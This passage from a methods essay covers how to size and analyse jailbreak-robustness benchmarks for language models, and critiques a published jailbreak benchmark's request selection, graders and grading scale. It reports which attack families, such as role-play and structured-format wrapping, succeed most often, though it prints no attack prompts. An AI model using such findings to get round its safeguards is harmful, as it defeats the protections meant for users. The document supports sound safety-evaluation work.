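The coefficient is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.000963), or 0.87. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 2 × 0.000963, or 4.4 points. A true gap of 10 points is 2.28 standard errors, so if the measured gap is normally distributed, the test will rank the two models in the wrong order about 1% of the time.

The next table repeats the calculation for five designs. A test that ordered the models by tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time.

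| Requests | Attacks | Graders | Coefficient | Wrong order, 10-point gap | Wrong order, 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.475 | 20% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.87 | 1% | 13% |
| 300 | 20 | 5 | 0.93 | under 0.1% | 5% |

The second and third designs both collect 1,000 responses per model. Using ten attacks instead of 900 extra requests cuts the chance of ranking two models 10 points apart in the wrong order from 18% to 5%.

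These figures leave out errors that all the graders share and that affect some models more than others. Such errors can reverse a ranking however large the test is, even when the graders agree well with people. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran standard significance tests on raw scores from automated graders. On five-point rating scales, the tests gave the most false positives when agreement, by several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect." For yes-or-no grades, higher agreement reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

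### From a tolerated error to a test size

A tester can run the calculation backwards. The first input is the smallest difference that matters, δ, and the second is the acceptable chance of getting the order wrong. The test is large enough if:

relative error variance ≤ δ² / (2z²)

Here z is 1.28 for a 10% chance of error, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. For a 5-point difference and a 10% chance of error, the limit is 0.0025 / 3.28, or 0.00076.

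Each term has to be under the limit by itself, which rules out many designs. A single grader contributes 0.001, so no number of requests or attacks can bring a one-grader test under the limit. The test also needs at least six attacks, because five contribute 0.004 / 5 = 0.0008, which is already too much. The real minimums are higher because the sum of the terms has to be under the limit.

Showing that two models differ significantly takes a larger test than ordering them correctly. The largest design in the table orders a pair 5 points apart correctly 95% of the time, but the observed gap is statistically significant (at the 5% level, with no correction for other comparisons) only about 38% of the time. For a pair 10 points apart, the gap is significant 91% of the time. An 80% chance of a significant result for a 5-point gap would require a relative error variance of about 0.00016, roughly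 a fifth of the limit above. A tester who must pick one model can use the looser limit, but a tester who wants to publish a claim that A is safer than B needs the stricter one.

### Why a coefficient of 0.8 or 0.9 is not enough

Testers often aim for a coefficient of 0.8 or 0.9, but the coefficient describes the whole group of models, and close pairs are harder to order. With the spread used here, a test with a coefficient of 0.9 misorders two models 5 points apart 9% of the time and two models 2 points apart 30% of the time.

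A wider mix of models raises the coefficient but doesn't make close pairs easier to order. If adding some very weak models doubled the standard deviation of the universe scores, the coefficient of the 100/10/1 design would rise from 0.78 to 0.94, but the chance of misordering two models 5 points apart would still be 20%.

Stanford AIMS Lab shows a related problem by calculating reliability separately for models of different ability. A prompt that a model almost always handles the same way provides little information about that model. On the log-odds scale, one prompt provides information equal to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the attack succeeds. For a test with 300 attack prompts, where the models' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 and chance in the responses is the only source of error, the reliability would be about 0.98 for a model that complies 20% of the time and 0.66 for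 one that complies 1% of the time. A test can therefore have a high overall reliability coefficient and still provide little information about the order of the most resistant models.

### The cheapest adequate design

Many combinations of requests, attacks and graders meet the same limit, so the tester can choose the cheapest. Suppose ten target models and the following invented prices:

- $10 to write and check a request
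- $200 to get an attack strategy working on all the models
- $0.08 to generate a response
- $0.02 for one verdict

The graders take turns grading responses, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, so each response needs only one verdict. Each attack prompt then costs $1 in total for all ten models. The next table gives the cheapest design that misorders two models 5 points apart at most 10% of the time.

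| Graders | Requests | Attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | Impossible |
| 2 | 162 | 29 | $12,100 |
| 3 | 105 | 17 | $6,200 |
| 4 | 104 | 13 | $5,000 |
| 5 | 80 | 13 | $4,400 |

Going from two graders to three nearly halves the cost, because the tester no longer has to make up for grader error with extra attacks. Adding more graders saves less. Similarly, the first few graders brought most of the gain in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The prices exclude human labels and grader setup, and are calculated as if all graders cost the same. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge making the same simplification.

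The 100/10/3 design from the earlier table, in which all three graders read every response, also costs $4,400 at these prices but misorders a 5-point pair 13% of the time. Reducing the error to 5% with five rotating graders requires 150 requests and 26 attacks and costs $10,600. Even with unlimited requests and attacks, a test with five graders would misorder a 2-point pair about 16% of the time.

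These calculations depend on components that a pilot estimates only roughly. With eight models, five attacks and three graders, the estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of nearly two for attacks, and by more for graders. The tester should repeat the search with each large component doubled and then halved. The table shows the effect of these changes on the $4,400 design, which has a 9.9% chance of misordering a 5-point pair if the original estimates are right.

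| Component | Wrong order if doubled | Cheapest adequate design if doubled | Wrong order if halved | Cheapest adequate design if halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model by attack (ma) | 14% | 85 requests, 22 attacks: $7,100 | 7% | 80 requests, 8 attacks: $3,000 |
| Model by grader (mg) | 13% | 130 requests, 18 attacks: $7,200 | 8% | 75 requests, 11 attacks: $3,800 |
| Model by request (mp) | 12% | 120 requests, 13 attacks: $5,400 | 9% | 70 requests, 12 attacks: $3,900 |
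| Sampled response (s) | 10% | 80 requests, 14 attacks: $4,700 | 10% | 85 requests, 12 attacks: $4,300 |

Doubling the sampled-response component barely changes the result, but the attack and grader components have a large effect even though they are much smaller. A larger pilot should therefore include more attacks and graders, not more responses per prompt.

A cautious tester could use 110 requests and 20 attacks, at a cost of $7,300. That design keeps the error at or below 10% even if any one of the four components is twice its estimate. If all the estimates are right, the error is about 7%.

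### Standard errors from the finished test

After the main test, the tester needs a standard error for each gap between models. The usual software calculates one by treating every response as an independent observation. In the $4,400 design, however, the 1,040 responses per model come from only 13 attacks and five graders, so the software would give a standard error of about 1.5 points for a gap when the real figure is 3.9.

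Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show that the certainty of a ranking depends on what is treated as the sample. They compared 15 models on MMLU, a knowledge test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, the models were clearly separated. When they averaged each model's answers within a subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, many ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The average gaps between models were the same in both analyses. When they treated prompt wordings as the sample, the ranks were nearly as clear as in the first analysis, even with only 57 wordings, so the uncertainty came mainly from the subjects. In a jailbreak test, attack strategies probably have the same role as subjects.

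One remedy is the *bootstrap*, which imitates a repeat of the test by resampling its own data. For a claim that treats requests, attacks and graders as random, the steps are:

1. Draw as many requests as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Do the same for attacks and for graders. If requests come in clusters of near-duplicates, draw whole clusters.
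2. Give each verdict a weight equal to the number of times its request was drawn, multiplied by the same counts for its attack and grader.
3. Recalculate every model's ASR with these weights and record the gaps. All the models must share the same draws, or the errors that should cancel between them will not.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of a gap across the repeats is its standard error.

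The bootstrap does not resample a facet that the claim treats as fixed. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary question lists, where a formula can replace it, but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes. A crossed jailbreak test uses such a scheme.

The method can overstate or understate uncertainty. Resampling three facets at once counts the noise in individual responses up to seven times over, so in the $4,400 design it would give about 5 points instead of 3.9. Resampling a short list understates the variance, by about a fifth in the case of five graders. Arawjo found that with fewer than 100 test items, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all the simulations, and strongly advises against using them at that size.

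The tester can instead re-estimate the variance components from the main test and put them into the formula for relative error. This avoids the overcounting but assumes that the components are the same for every model. With either method, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small when an estimate depends on only a few attacks or graders. If attacks are the main source of error and there are 13 of them, 2.18 is closer.

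### Rank intervals and ties

Chandrahas notes that the correction for multiple comparisons must cover every pair the ranking compares, not only neighbors in the table. *Holm's method* is a simple choice. With ten pairs, it tests the gap with the smallest p-value at a significance level of 5% divided by ten, the next at 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first gap that isn't significant.

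Suppose five models have the ASRs in the next table, and every gap has a standard error of 3.0 points, as in the 300/20/5 design. The largest gap has to exceed 8.5 points. The seventh largest, 9 points between B and D, exceeds its threshold of 7.6. The eighth, 6 points between B and C, falls short of its threshold of 7.3. Without correction, the threshold would be 5.9, and the tester would declare B safer than C.

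A *rank interval* uses these results to give each model a range of plausible ranks. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models significantly more resistant than it. The worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly less resistant than it.

| Model | ASR | Significantly more resistant | Significantly less resistant | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
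| A | 8% | None | C, D, E | 1–2 |
| B | 13% | None | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | 19% | A | E | 2–4 |
| D | 22% | A, B | E | 3–4 |
| E | 34% | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

The test separates A from C, but not A from B or B from C. These ties cannot be sorted into tiers, so a league table that gives A and B one color and C and D another would hide the tie between B and C. Reporting a rank interval for each model and a list of the separated pairs avoids this.

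The intervals in the table are *simultaneous*, meaning that all five would be correct in at least 95% of repeated tests. *Marginal* intervals give the same guarantee for one model at a time. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for rank intervals, gives the example of a researcher interested only in the United Kingdom's rank in an international comparison of math scores. The UK came 13th, with a marginal interval from 7th to 23rd. A developer asking about its own model can use a marginal interval, but anyone who publishes a whole ranking needs simultaneous ones. *Tukey's method*, an older technique that applies one threshold to every pair, also produces simultaneous intervals. For the models in the table, its threshold is about 8.3 points and it separates the same pairs. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) points out that simultaneous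 intervals also identify which models could be the best, which in the table are A and B.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that ranking the models in every bootstrap repeat, instead of using tests, fails when models are truly tied. In their simulations with ties, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from corrected tests. The bootstrap fails because it treats chance gaps in the data as real. The tester can still use resampling to get the standard errors of the gaps, and then build the ranks from tests.

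Comparisons that use the same requests tend to have correlated errors. Holm's method doesn't account for this, so it is stricter than it needs to be. For significance tests on 30 or more items, Arawjo recommends the *Romano–Wolf* procedure, which uses resampling to account for the correlation.

A large test can also separate models whose difference is too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a chosen margin instead of zero. With a margin of 5 points, the number of separated pairs in the example falls from seven to four: A and D, A and E, B and E, and C and E. The published claim then matches the smallest difference used to plan the test.

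All these intervals describe a model's rank averaged over attacks. A company worried about the next new attack may want to know the rank under that attack alone, which can vary much more. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* gives a method for new tasks that also works for new attacks. For each model, the tester calculates a rank interval under each attack, sorts the lower limits and the upper limits separately, and takes an extreme value from each list. With 20 attacks and a 95% interval for each, the range from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit contains the model's rank under a new attack at least 85% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the new attack comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

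### Simple error bars and hierarchical models

Most benchmark papers still don't report error bars. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Miller's 2024 paper has strongly influenced the current effort to change this. It proposed reporting a standard error next to every score, using larger standard errors when questions are clustered, and comparing models question by question.

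Miller illustrates the benefit with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on a math test, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points. It loses by about 3 points on a coding test and a multilingual one, but both of those intervals include zero. The only real evidence therefore favors Galleon, even though the scores alone make Dreadnought seem better overall.

Miller's formulas account for the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers, but not for the choice of attacks or graders. Hierarchical models, such as the mixed models used to analyze a pilot, can include every facet at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that the two approaches are closely related, because a simple random-effects model gives Miller's standard errors when two language models are compared and extends them to any number.

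*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's guidance published as NIST AI 800-3, compares methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. For a claim about the benchmark's own questions, the simple standard error was too large because it includes variation from choosing questions, which the claim treats as fixed. For a claim about similar questions in general, it was valid, but having the models answer each question several times gave narrower intervals. A *generalized linear mixed model*, a mixed model that works on the log-odds scale for yes-or-no results, gave the narrowest intervals. NIST says that this extra precision requires more assumptions about the data, although the model provides ways to check some of them.

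In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) argue that Miller's methods need too much data for expensive tests, and propose Bayesian hierarchical models instead. The main advantage of these models is *partial pooling*, which pulls an estimate from a small group toward the average of similar groups. If a tester has only ten responses for one hazard category, that category's estimated ASR will depend partly on the other categories and will be less erratic.

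Pooling also prevents the largest group from dominating the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, whereas HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two groups' scores. A tester could get a similar result by averaging the two percentages, but would need another way to calculate the error.

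Luettgau and colleagues also say that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one statistical model estimates everything together. That is reasonable if the statistical model pools the target models' scores, which shrinks chance gaps between them. If it estimates each target model independently, the intervals are much like uncorrected ones.

Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing two models is harder to defend. Two models count as different if their 95% intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 2 points, the intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 7.8 points, although a direct test of the gap would need just 5.5. Models with intervals of 9% to 11% and 5% to 28% would count as equivalent under this rule, when the overlap shows only that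 the second model needs more data. Luettgau and colleagues could instead use their Bayesian model to estimate the probability that the gap is smaller than the chosen margin.

For a balanced, fully crossed test with thousands of responses, the choice of method probably matters little. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary compared two models and found differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests. Hierarchical models are more useful when some categories have few requests, some tested models faced fewer attacks, or successes are rare. They take more work because the analyst must choose starting assumptions and check that the software has settled on a stable answer. With only three to five graders, those assumptions can strongly affect the estimated grader variance. If a pair of models is separated under one reasonable analysis and tied under another, the tester should report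 a tie.

### Reporting checklist

A published ranking should give:

- the claim, including which facets are fixed and which are random, and the larger set that each random facet represents
- the numbers of requests, request clusters, attack strategies, responses per attack prompt and graders, and whether every model met the same ones
- the variance components, their uncertainty and the models used to estimate them
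- the smallest difference that matters and the chance of misordering two models that far apart
- each model's ASR, with the gap and its confidence interval for every pair
- the method for calculating errors, the units it resampled or treated as random, and the correction for multiple comparisons
- a rank interval for each model, with ties shown as ties
- the graders' error rates on each target model, measured against human labels
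- the verdict on every response, so that others can repeat the analysis under a different claim

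## Check a published ranking: MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, grades eight named open-weight models on how well they resist jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues describe its design in enough detail to check several items on the reporting checklist. They publish no standard errors, so the standard errors below are rough calculations from the published rates.

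### The design and the main results

The panel has three "Accessible" models with up to 31 billion parameters and five "Large" ones. Maple and colleagues chose them by number of downloads, so known strengths and weaknesses did not influence the choice. The test has 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy. Every model received the requests first undisguised, as a baseline, and then with attacks applied. Maple and colleagues ran twelve attacks but report results for eleven, because they found the graders could not reliably assess the twelfth.

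A group of automated graders scored each response from 0 to 2 on how far it legitimizes the harm and from 0 to 2 on how far it enables the harm. For nine of the hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response that endorses a crime can therefore count as a successful jailbreak even if it contains no useful instructions.

Across all models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the *Resilience Gap*. Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate (35.7%), followed by attacks that wrap the request in a structured format (32.8%). Rates for encoding, direct override and small changes to the text ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%.

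The three Accessible models had an average gap of about 21 points. Since the average over all eight models was 7.57, the five Large models must have averaged about −0.5. Three of the Large models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than at baseline. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the size classes preliminary, and it depends partly on where the size cutoff is set. Gemma 4 31B, whose name puts it at the 31-billion-parameter limit, counts as Large. Counting it as Accessible would cut that class's average gap below 16 points.

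The v1.0 results cannot show whether models have improved since v0.5. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 anonymous models on v0.5 with 1,200 requests covering 12 hazards, and reported a gap of 19.8 points. All 39 models did worse under attack. The gap was smaller in v1.0, but the two releases used different models, requests, attacks and graders, and any of these could explain the difference.

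### How the requests were chosen

Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark and ran them on 12 models. They kept the prompts that had at least two responses graded unsafe, ranked these by how many models had responded safely, and took the top 75 in each hazard. Two people then picked 24 of the 75 in each hazard, preferring short, direct prompts that are easy to disguise.

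This procedure can select prompts because of grading mistakes. Suppose all 12 models refuse a prompt and the graders wrongly flag 5% of safe responses, with independent errors. The prompt has a 12% chance of collecting two or more flags. With roughly 1,000 prompts per hazard, prompts like this could fill all 75 places. The human reviewers would not have caught the problem, because they judged the wording of the prompts, not the responses.

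Maple and colleagues do not name the 12 screening models. If any of them are also in the ranking, their responses helped determine the test used to rank them. The requests are public, so developers may have trained their models on them.

The choice of attack settings raises a similar concern. Maple and colleagues chose them using three development models, one of which, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, is also in the ranking. Another version of that model helped write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues disclose both facts and calculate that dropping that attack would not change Qwen's grade. Their calculation does not cover the choice of settings, which could have made all eleven attacks slightly too strong against Qwen.

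### Whether every model met the same test

MLCommons keeps secret which attacks it applied to which requests, but the published rates suggest that it used nearly every combination. With one response per attack prompt, eight models, 24 requests and 11 attacks would produce 2,112 responses per hazard. Six of the 11 published hazard rates match a whole number of unsafe responses out of 2,112. The other five match if one to three responses are missing.

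The design is probably not perfectly crossed, because Maple and colleagues substituted a different attack from the same category when an attack failed to transform a request properly. This should have little effect on the ranking as long as all the models received the same substitute.

### What 24 requests per hazard can show

At baseline, each hazard has 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models). The 1.56% unsafe rate for violent crimes is three responses, and the 3.65% rate for indiscriminate weapons is seven. These hazards have the two largest Resilience Gaps, at 15.11 and 14.20 points, but a few different verdicts at baseline could reverse their order.

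Under attack, the hazards' rates range from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property. The 2,112 responses behind each rate come from only 24 requests. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.1 across models and attacks, those 2,112 responses contain as much information as about 220 independent ones, and each rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The measured rates of eleven hazards with identical true rates would then typically span about 8 points, the same spread that Maple and colleagues observed. These rates are therefore weak evidence that models resist some hazards better than others.

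We can learn even less about a single model from 24 requests. If a model handles all 24 plain requests in a hazard safely, its true unsafe rate for that hazard could still be about 12%. MLCommons sensibly withholds the results for each model and hazard because it cannot yet give them proper margins of error.

### How far apart two models must be

Each model's overall rate under attack comes from about 2,900 responses to the same 264 requests. For a model with the average rate of 18.65%, the standard error is 0.7 points if a request's results are unrelated across attacks, and 2.4 points if they are identical. Both standard errors apply to claims about the eleven attacks tested.

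A claim about attacks in general has a larger error. With the invented variance components from the earlier examples, the gap between two models would have a standard error of about 3.3 points if the claim covers only these graders, and about 5.6 points if it also covers others. With a standard error of 3.3 points, the largest of the 28 gaps between pairs of models would have to exceed about 10 points to be significant under Holm's method.

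The real components could be larger. In v0.5, Goel and colleagues found that all but one of the attacks lowered at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points, and all but one raised at least one model's safe rate above its baseline. Some of this spread comes from differences in the models' overall resistance, but it also suggests that the ranking depends heavily on which attacks the test includes.

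Each model's baseline rests on only 264 responses, which adds further error to the Resilience Gap. For a model with average rates, the gap has a standard error of about 2 points even if the attacks are fixed. The 3.3-point gap for GPT-OSS 120B could therefore be due to chance, and so could a small negative gap. Sampling ten responses to each plain request would reduce this error with little extra work.

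### One reference model sets every grade

MLCommons grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, the second-best Accessible model at baseline. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good," between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good," from 1.5 to just under 3 is "Fair," and 3 or more is "Poor." "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%.

Suppose the reference rate comes from the 264 plain requests, of which 29 produced unsafe responses. The rate is then 11.0%, close to the panel's average, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 15.3%. The table shows how this uncertainty affects two other models.

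| Unsafe rate under attack | Grade if the reference rate is 7.8% | Grade if it is 11.0% | Grade if it is 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.65% | Fair | Fair | Good |
| 30% | Poor | Fair | Fair |

An error in the reference rate moves all the boundaries together, so it cannot change the order of the models' unsafe rates, but it can change several grades at once. A company that requires a grade of "Good" might reject a model only because the reference model's measured unsafe rate was too low by chance.

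### The human labels

To measure the graders' accuracy, Maple and colleagues collected 859 human-labeled responses from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models. Nine people independently labeled 40 of the responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict. One person labeled the other 819. The 0.88 is encouraging, but it doesn't measure that person's mistakes or biases on those 819.

The labels also don't cover responses to two attacks added to the benchmark later, at least one of which is among the eleven in the results. Maple and colleagues used the same labels to choose between candidate graders, so the chosen grader's error rates on those labels are probably a little too low.

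The chosen graders missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. In v0.5, the figures were 17.1% and 29.7% on a different set of 921 responses, and Goel and colleagues said they would not accept that accuracy for v1.0. MLCommons's Q&A about v0.5 listed lower grader error rates among the planned improvements. Because the two labeled sets differ, the graders may not have become worse, but the published figures show no clear improvement.

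### Why the error rates do not carry over

The published error rates cannot be right for the benchmark as a whole. If T is the true share of unsafe responses, the graders should flag:

83.6% × T + 37.9% × (1 − T)

This is smallest when T is zero, where it equals 37.9%. But the graders flagged 18.65% of responses under attack and 11.08% at baseline. Solving for T under attack gives (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9), or −42%, which is impossible.

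The graders must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark than in the labeled set. If they flagged unsafe responses more often than safe ones, they wrongly flagged at most 18.65% of safe responses to attacks. The labeled set probably contained fewer plain refusals, which the graders look for first and easily recognize. The difficulty of grading responses to attacks, which Maple and colleagues blame for the high error rates, does not explain the mismatch, because most of the benchmark's responses were also to attacks.

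The next table shows how much the true rates depend on the unknown false-flag rate, assuming the graders still catch 83.6% of unsafe responses.

| False-flag rate | True unsafe rate at baseline | True unsafe rate under attack | True Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.3% | 22.3% | 9.1 points |
| 5% | 7.7% | 17.4% | 9.6 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 11.8% | 10.3 points |

If the grader's error rates are the same in both conditions, the true gap is larger than the reported 7.57 points. But attacks can produce encoded or fictional answers that are harder to grade. If the false-flag rate was 5% at baseline and 13% under attack, the true rates of unsafe answers would be 7.7% and 8.0%, and nearly all of the reported gap would be grading error. The 21-point average gap for the Accessible models is harder to explain this way, because their false-flag rate would have to rise by more than 20 points.

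### Whether relative grades cancel the errors

Maple and colleagues argue that the graders were stable enough to support relative grades, because comparing every model with the same reference cancels part of the error they share. Goel and colleagues made a similar argument for v0.5. The argument is correct for some errors. For example, if the graders miss the same share of every model's unsafe responses and never flag safe ones, all the rates shrink by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same.

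False flags add to each model's rate instead of multiplying it, so they do not cancel in this way. In the invented example below, the graders catch 83.6% of unsafe responses from every model.

| Model | True unsafe rate | False-flag rate | Observed unsafe rate | Ratio to reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 10% | 11.5% | 1.00 | Good |
| A | 8% | 10% | 15.9% | 1.38 | Good |
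| B | 8% | 6% | 12.2% | 1.06 | Good |
| C | 8% | 12% | 17.7% | 1.55 | Fair |

Model A is four times as likely as the reference to give an unsafe response. It should get a "Poor" but gets a "Good," even though the graders make the same errors on both models. The ranking still correctly places Model A below the reference.

Models B and C are equally safe, but C gets a lower grade because the graders wrongly flag more of its safe responses. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary by attack, hazard, model and condition, and so may not cancel out. This caveat seriously weakens their case for the grades, because they publish no error rates for individual models. The 859 labeled responses come from 12 models, an average of about 72 per model, which is too few to estimate those rates precisely.

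False flags also make the top grade very hard to earn. One flag in the 264 baseline responses is a rate of 0.4%, which is too high for "Excellent", so a model must have none. If the graders wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model would get no flags only 7% of the time.

MLCommons had set itself a stricter standard eight months earlier. In February, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) declined to publish comparative results in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* because nobody had checked how reliable the graders were on each attack. Publishing the results, they wrote, "would risk misleading interpretation." They made the per-attack check a criterion for the next benchmark, but v1.0 gives only error rates pooled over all the attacks.

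### A design study without variance components

Maple and colleagues call v1.0 a "design study" in the sense of generalizability theory, but they describe a G-study, which is the first step. More importantly, they publish no variance components, and the average rates for each attack category cannot replace them.

MLCommons reports that the human labels seemed to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the annotator, and concludes that future labels should cover more models. More models would help, but this observation is weak support for adding them, because labels should vary between models if some are safer than others. The better reason is that the graders' errors may differ between models, which MLCommons has not yet measured.

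MLCommons already has most of the data for a proper G-study:

- **The existing verdicts.** About 23,000 verdicts, sorted by model, request and attack, are enough to estimate the model-by-attack and model-by-request components for these graders.
- **A second group of graders.** Running different graders on the stored responses would show how much the ranking depends on the graders, without any new queries to the target models.
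- **Repeated responses.** MLCommons would need to collect a second response to some of the attack prompts.
- **Human labels for each ranked model.** These would reveal errors that all the graders share.

Other researchers have released verdicts at this level of detail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* dataset records whether attacks succeeded against six models, using 113 attack programs and 50 requests from AdvBench. It has only one grader, so it can't be used to measure how much verdicts vary between graders. MLCommons has good reasons to keep its attack prompts secret, but it could replace the attack names with numbers, or publish only the variance components, which would give attackers almost nothing to use.

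For v1.1, Maple and colleagues plan a larger set of human labels with disagreements resolved, a new grader design, requests from AILuminate's private set, more attacks and a broader choice of models. They also say that the variance from each part of the test should be used to decide what to expand and by how much, but they have to estimate those variances first. They say the 24-request baseline is the easiest sample to enlarge. Enlarging it would make the Resilience Gaps more precise, but the order of the models under attack probably depends more on the attacks and graders.
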